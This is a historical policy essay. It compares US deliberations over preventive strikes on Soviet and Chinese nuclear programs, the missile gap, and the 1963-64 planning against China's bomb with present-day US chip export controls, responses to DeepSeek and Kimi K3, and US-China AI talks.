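President Eisenhower reopened the question of preventive war after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The next month, in a memorandum to his secretary of state, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Army Chief of Staff Matthew Ridgway objected strongly. Eisenhower decided against the idea. That June he asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined, starving region that stretched from Germany to the Pacific.

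By December, the National Security Council (1954) was considering a draft policy under which the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". Its planners accepted that a Soviet "technological break-through" might one day convince Moscow that it could destroy the United States without retaliation. They rejected preventive war anyway, partly because large-scale military action would be unacceptable to the allies. Some planners wanted to add that Soviet leaders might attack first if they thought an American attack was coming. In a later report, the Council also ruled out preventive war to reduce Chinese military power.

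These rejections were sincere, but the United States also lacked a good opportunity. While the Soviets could not yet retaliate with atomic weapons, the United States had few of its own, only about a dozen in mid-1947. In 1949 a committee of officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. A few years later the United States had enough bombs for a far more destructive attack, but by then the Soviets had bombs too.

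### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same kind of rocket. American intelligence agencies began forecasting how many ICBMs Moscow would soon have. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "missile gap" was the difference between those forecasts and the number of missiles the United States planned to build.

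In August 1960 the agencies could not agree and gave three forecasts for mid-1961. In September 1961, working from satellite photographs, they revised the figure sharply.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
| Estimate from satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Later evidence suggests that only about four Soviet intercontinental missiles were ready for use. The Air Force, which would own most of the American missiles built in response, gave the highest forecast. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, but even that was at least double the later estimate. When evidence is this thin, analysts can easily favor the assumptions that suit their service without being dishonest.

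*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird 2013) describes the role of the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, which eventually settled whether there was a missile gap. Corona returned its first pictures in August 1960, but Soviet missiles might still have been hidden in unphotographed parts of Siberia. Definitive proof arrived only in late 1961, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. John F. Kennedy had meanwhile campaigned for president on the gap. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, studied the photographs soon after taking office and said in February 1961 that he saw no sign of a large Soviet program.

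The fear of falling behind led to a buildup. Officers mostly used the missile gap to ask for more missiles and bombers. Kennedy and McNamara bought many, settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though some Air Force generals wanted several times as many.

US officials seriously studied striking first after the fear had faded. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range weapons, for use if fighting over the city led toward nuclear war. A disarming strike looked possible once officials knew how few of these weapons the Soviets had. This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that a state may be more dangerous when it is ahead and has something to protect. But nobody could promise Kennedy that the attack would destroy every Soviet weapon, and a few surviving weapons could have killed millions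 of Americans. He did not order the attack, and the crisis eased.

Instead the administration publicized its advantage. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. The administration meant the speech to deter Moscow, but Soviet leaders also learned from it that Washington knew how weak their nuclear forces were. The next year Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this weakness.

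### Kennedy, Johnson and China's first bomb

China's first atomic bomb is a closer precedent for the feared AI breakthrough than either earlier case, because the rival was China, the danger was a single technical success, and officials could see it coming. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified documents that the Pentagon drew up plans for air attacks on the Chinese program, the CIA studied commando raids, and American envoys asked Moscow to help. These findings contradict McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who later dismissed discussions of attacking the program as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

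Most of the pressure came from civilians. A former adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Bundy told the CIA director that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remembered the president wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. But during Kennedy's first two years, nobody in the government had produced a comprehensive study of what a nuclear China would do.

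The Joint Chiefs were more cautious. In February 1963 Nitze, by then at the Pentagon, asked them how the United States could make China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. They replied in April with options ranging from propaganda to a blockade, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his cover note, General Curtis LeMay, one of the most aggressive commanders of the Cold War, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". He pointed out that Beijing might not comply even if it signed, and that an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. The Chiefs thought Soviet help would make a great difference but doubted that Moscow would offer any.

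Bundy raised the Chinese nuclear program with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, without success. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. A Pentagon official had already written a paper that ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. Khrushchev refused, telling Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained because countries without them shouted the loudest.

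Washington then turned to Taiwan. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed that the United States fly Taiwanese commandos to the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as distant as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without losing their planes. He had approved the disastrous landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier, and he said he wanted no more plans based on hope. He still let the CIA and Taiwan study the idea together.

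The officers kept planning despite LeMay's doubts in April. In November General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave his colleagues a paper on how to prevent or delay a Chinese bomb. In December they finished a plan for a conventional air attack, which required so many flights that they suggested also considering a nuclear attack on the same sites. Like the American generals in Betts's study, they were cautious about starting a war but not about how much force they might use in one.

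Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, offered the most effective resistance. In a study circulated in October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. Beijing would have strong reason to stay cautious because American forces could destroy China and China could not strike the United States. He expected Beijing to use the bomb mostly to deter an attack on China and to impress its neighbors. He thought Washington could meet that threat by reassuring its allies and keeping strong conventional forces nearby.

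Robert Johnson finished a second study, on attacking the program, in April 1964. He saw real benefits, especially that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs of their own. But he found stronger objections:

- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- An attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would have better air defenses and underground plants.
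- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- Much of the world would see the attack as unprovoked.

Of the five beliefs, Johnson accepted that China was close and disputed nearly all the others. Bundy complained that a paper based on these studies made the problem sound too mild. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later argued that Johnson had given too little weight to the effect of a strike on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that losing two or three big cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

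Robert Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence, which was worse than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, in western China. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had begun producing suitable uranium in January 1964. A commando raid that destroyed only Baotou would have missed the source of the bomb's material. In August, CIA analysts concluded that a test was unlikely before the end of the year.

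On September 15, 1964, McNamara, Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and CIA director John McCone decided to let China test rather than carry out "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they left open an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. President Johnson agreed. They also approached Moscow again, but on September 25 Dobrynin told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its bomb on October 16.

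Burr and Richelson give several reasons why the United States did not attack. Moscow refused to help, Robert Johnson's studies made the danger look tolerable, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid war with China, particularly weeks before an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Some of this was luck, since Kennedy had been more alarmed than Lyndon Johnson and nobody can know what he would have done had he lived. The case is good evidence that careful analysis can restrain a government, though not that it always will.

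The reassuring forecasts of China's behavior proved much more accurate than Kennedy's. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not start attacking its neighbors under the protection of its arsenal. President Johnson played down the test, and his administration tried to slow the program by blocking its access to advanced equipment. Some fear remained, and in 1965 Navy officials, including Nitze, by then Navy secretary, proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

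### Chip controls

Washington has also relied mainly on trade controls against Chinese AI. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The department justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

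Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the broader aim three weeks earlier at an SCSP conference. He said the United States had for years tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This went further than the AI commission's 2021 proposal to stay at least two generations ahead. The United States can keep a fixed lead while China improves, as long as it improves too, but seeking the largest possible lead gives it a reason to hold China back.

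The policy has changed direction several times since then.

| Date | Change | Main officials behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Sullivan and his staff, with the Commerce Department |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Trump's Commerce Department |
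| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trump, with support from Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers | Trump, with support from Sacks |
| November 2026 | Licenses required for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | Commerce Department |

The first rules covered only chips that combined high processing power with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these redesigned chips to train the model behind its famous January 2025 release.

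Sacks and Lutnick defended the later sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny customers to Huawei, which makes competing chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump with a similar argument. The argument partly resembles Ding's view that widespread use of a technology matters more than inventing it. But the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. A government convinced that a Chinese lead in AI would be decisive would be very unlikely to allow such sales in exchange for a share of the revenue.

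The November 2026 rule closed another gap, which had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand. Operators now need licenses for advanced chips if their data centers supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to such computing power entirely. Successful sabotage might cause a similar delay, but with a much greater risk of war.

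Denying a rival what it needs can still be dangerous. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Trachtenberg argues that President Roosevelt deliberately provoked Japan to bring the United States into the war against Germany, a claim that Betts finds "hard to take". China's position is less desperate than Japan's was, because Chinese companies can make weaker chips, smuggle better ones and train models more slowly, whereas Japan's navy would have run out of fuel.

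### How Washington reacted to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price, and a week later it caused a sudden fall in American technology stocks. China had not pulled ahead, so this was only a small test of how Washington would respond to a breakthrough, but the release was a surprise and no one had prepared a response.

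The military first responded to DeepSeek by restricting its own personnel's use of it. CNBC reported that the Navy had told personnel by email not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" because of security and ethical concerns. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon employees had used the service on work computers for at least two days before the department began to block it. Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said cheaper AI could be a good thing.

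Other officials wanted to know how DeepSeek had done it. Sacks said there was substantial evidence that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Lutnick told senators that China should compete without American tools. Within days, officials were discussing limits on sales of the H20 chip to China, which they imposed in April. They dropped the limits in July, even though a senior State Department official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

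The one hint of more aggressive US action came in late January, when DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, which Chinese state media traced to addresses in the United States. This is very weak evidence of government involvement, since hackers can rent computers anywhere and often target services that suddenly become famous. But it does show how a Chinese company might mistake an ordinary cyberattack for a US government one in a more serious crisis.

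After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, officials responded much as they had before, speaking of theft and then tightening the supply of chips. Both times, the public response was faster and milder than the planning against China's atomic bomb.

### Talks with China about AI

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. Chhabra had also worked on the chip controls, so the proposals for cooperation came from one of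 the people Beijing blamed for holding China back.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was relatively easy to agree on because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The agreement included no inspections and did not limit how capable either country's AI could become. But it was the first time the two leaders had jointly accepted any restriction on military AI, and it came while China was refusing wider nuclear arms talks.

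Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to arrange further talks. By September Washington was expecting a visit from Xi, but in November the Commerce Department still introduced its rule on overseas data centers. Each side seems willing to talk about accidents and nuclear weapons while competing over everything else. Kennedy similarly signed a test ban treaty with Moscow in 1963 during a missile buildup.

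The talks have so far produced only one sentence about nuclear weapons and a promise of more talks, while chip controls are legally binding, have staff to enforce them and cause companies to lose money. An official who wanted to respond quickly to a Chinese breakthrough would therefore find it easier to tighten a chip rule than to propose a limit that both countries could verify.

### Where the Cold War cases fit AI

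The missile gap ended because analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs. Satellite photographs of data centers can help analysts estimate how much power they use, but cannot show which model is running inside or how good it is. China's bomb is a better comparison, because in 1963 analysts had pictures of the right buildings but misunderstood what went on in them. Released AI models are easier to study than any Cold War weapon. American testers could download Kimi K3 and measure what it could do within days, which they could not do with a Soviet missile. The most serious uncertainty is about models that a Chinese company has finished but not released.

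AI is also developing faster than China's nuclear program did. China took almost ten years from Mao's decision in January 1955 to its first nuclear test. Robert Johnson spent about a year and a half on his two studies, and they reached senior officials in time to inform their decisions. In 2026, most estimates put the American lead in AI at well under a year. If intelligence agencies reported that China was about to pull ahead, an analyst would have only weeks to do similar work. The Pentagon's new committee on AGI could do much of it beforehand.

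An attack on an AI laboratory would also gain less time. Johnson thought that a strike would gain four or five years, but a laboratory with backups might need only months to recover, and its competitors would keep working in the meantime.

China's bomb program belonged to the state and had one purpose. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are companies whose models write software and answer students' questions, and the army sometimes uses them too. An attack on one of these companies would hit a business with customers around the world, and the company's military value would be much harder to prove than a bomb factory's. Private ownership also changes the politics in Washington. No large American company profited in 1963 from selling China the means to build its bomb, but Nvidia now profits from selling it AI chips. American AI developers, meanwhile, gain when their Chinese competitors have fewer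 chips.

Kennedy also had a possible partner in the Soviet Union, which was quarreling with China. Russia is now much closer to China, and it is hard to think of another power whose support could make an American strike look like the will of the international community. If LeMay was right about how much Soviet help mattered, the lack of such a partner is a strong argument against a strike.

The greatest difference between 1964 and now is China's ability to retaliate. In 1964 it had no nuclear weapons that could reach the United States, and American officials still judged an attack too dangerous. It now has more than 600 warheads, many of them on missiles that can hit American cities. By the standards presidents applied in the Cold War, an open strike on Chinese AI should be much less attractive than a raid on Lanzhou was.

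The precedents are less reassuring about secret sabotage. Robert Johnson considered covert action the most politically feasible way to attack China's program, as long as Washington could deny involvement. But he found no good way to do it, because commandos and aircraft leave evidence. A cyberattack comes closer to the anonymous attack Kennedy had in mind than anything the CIA could offer him in 1963.
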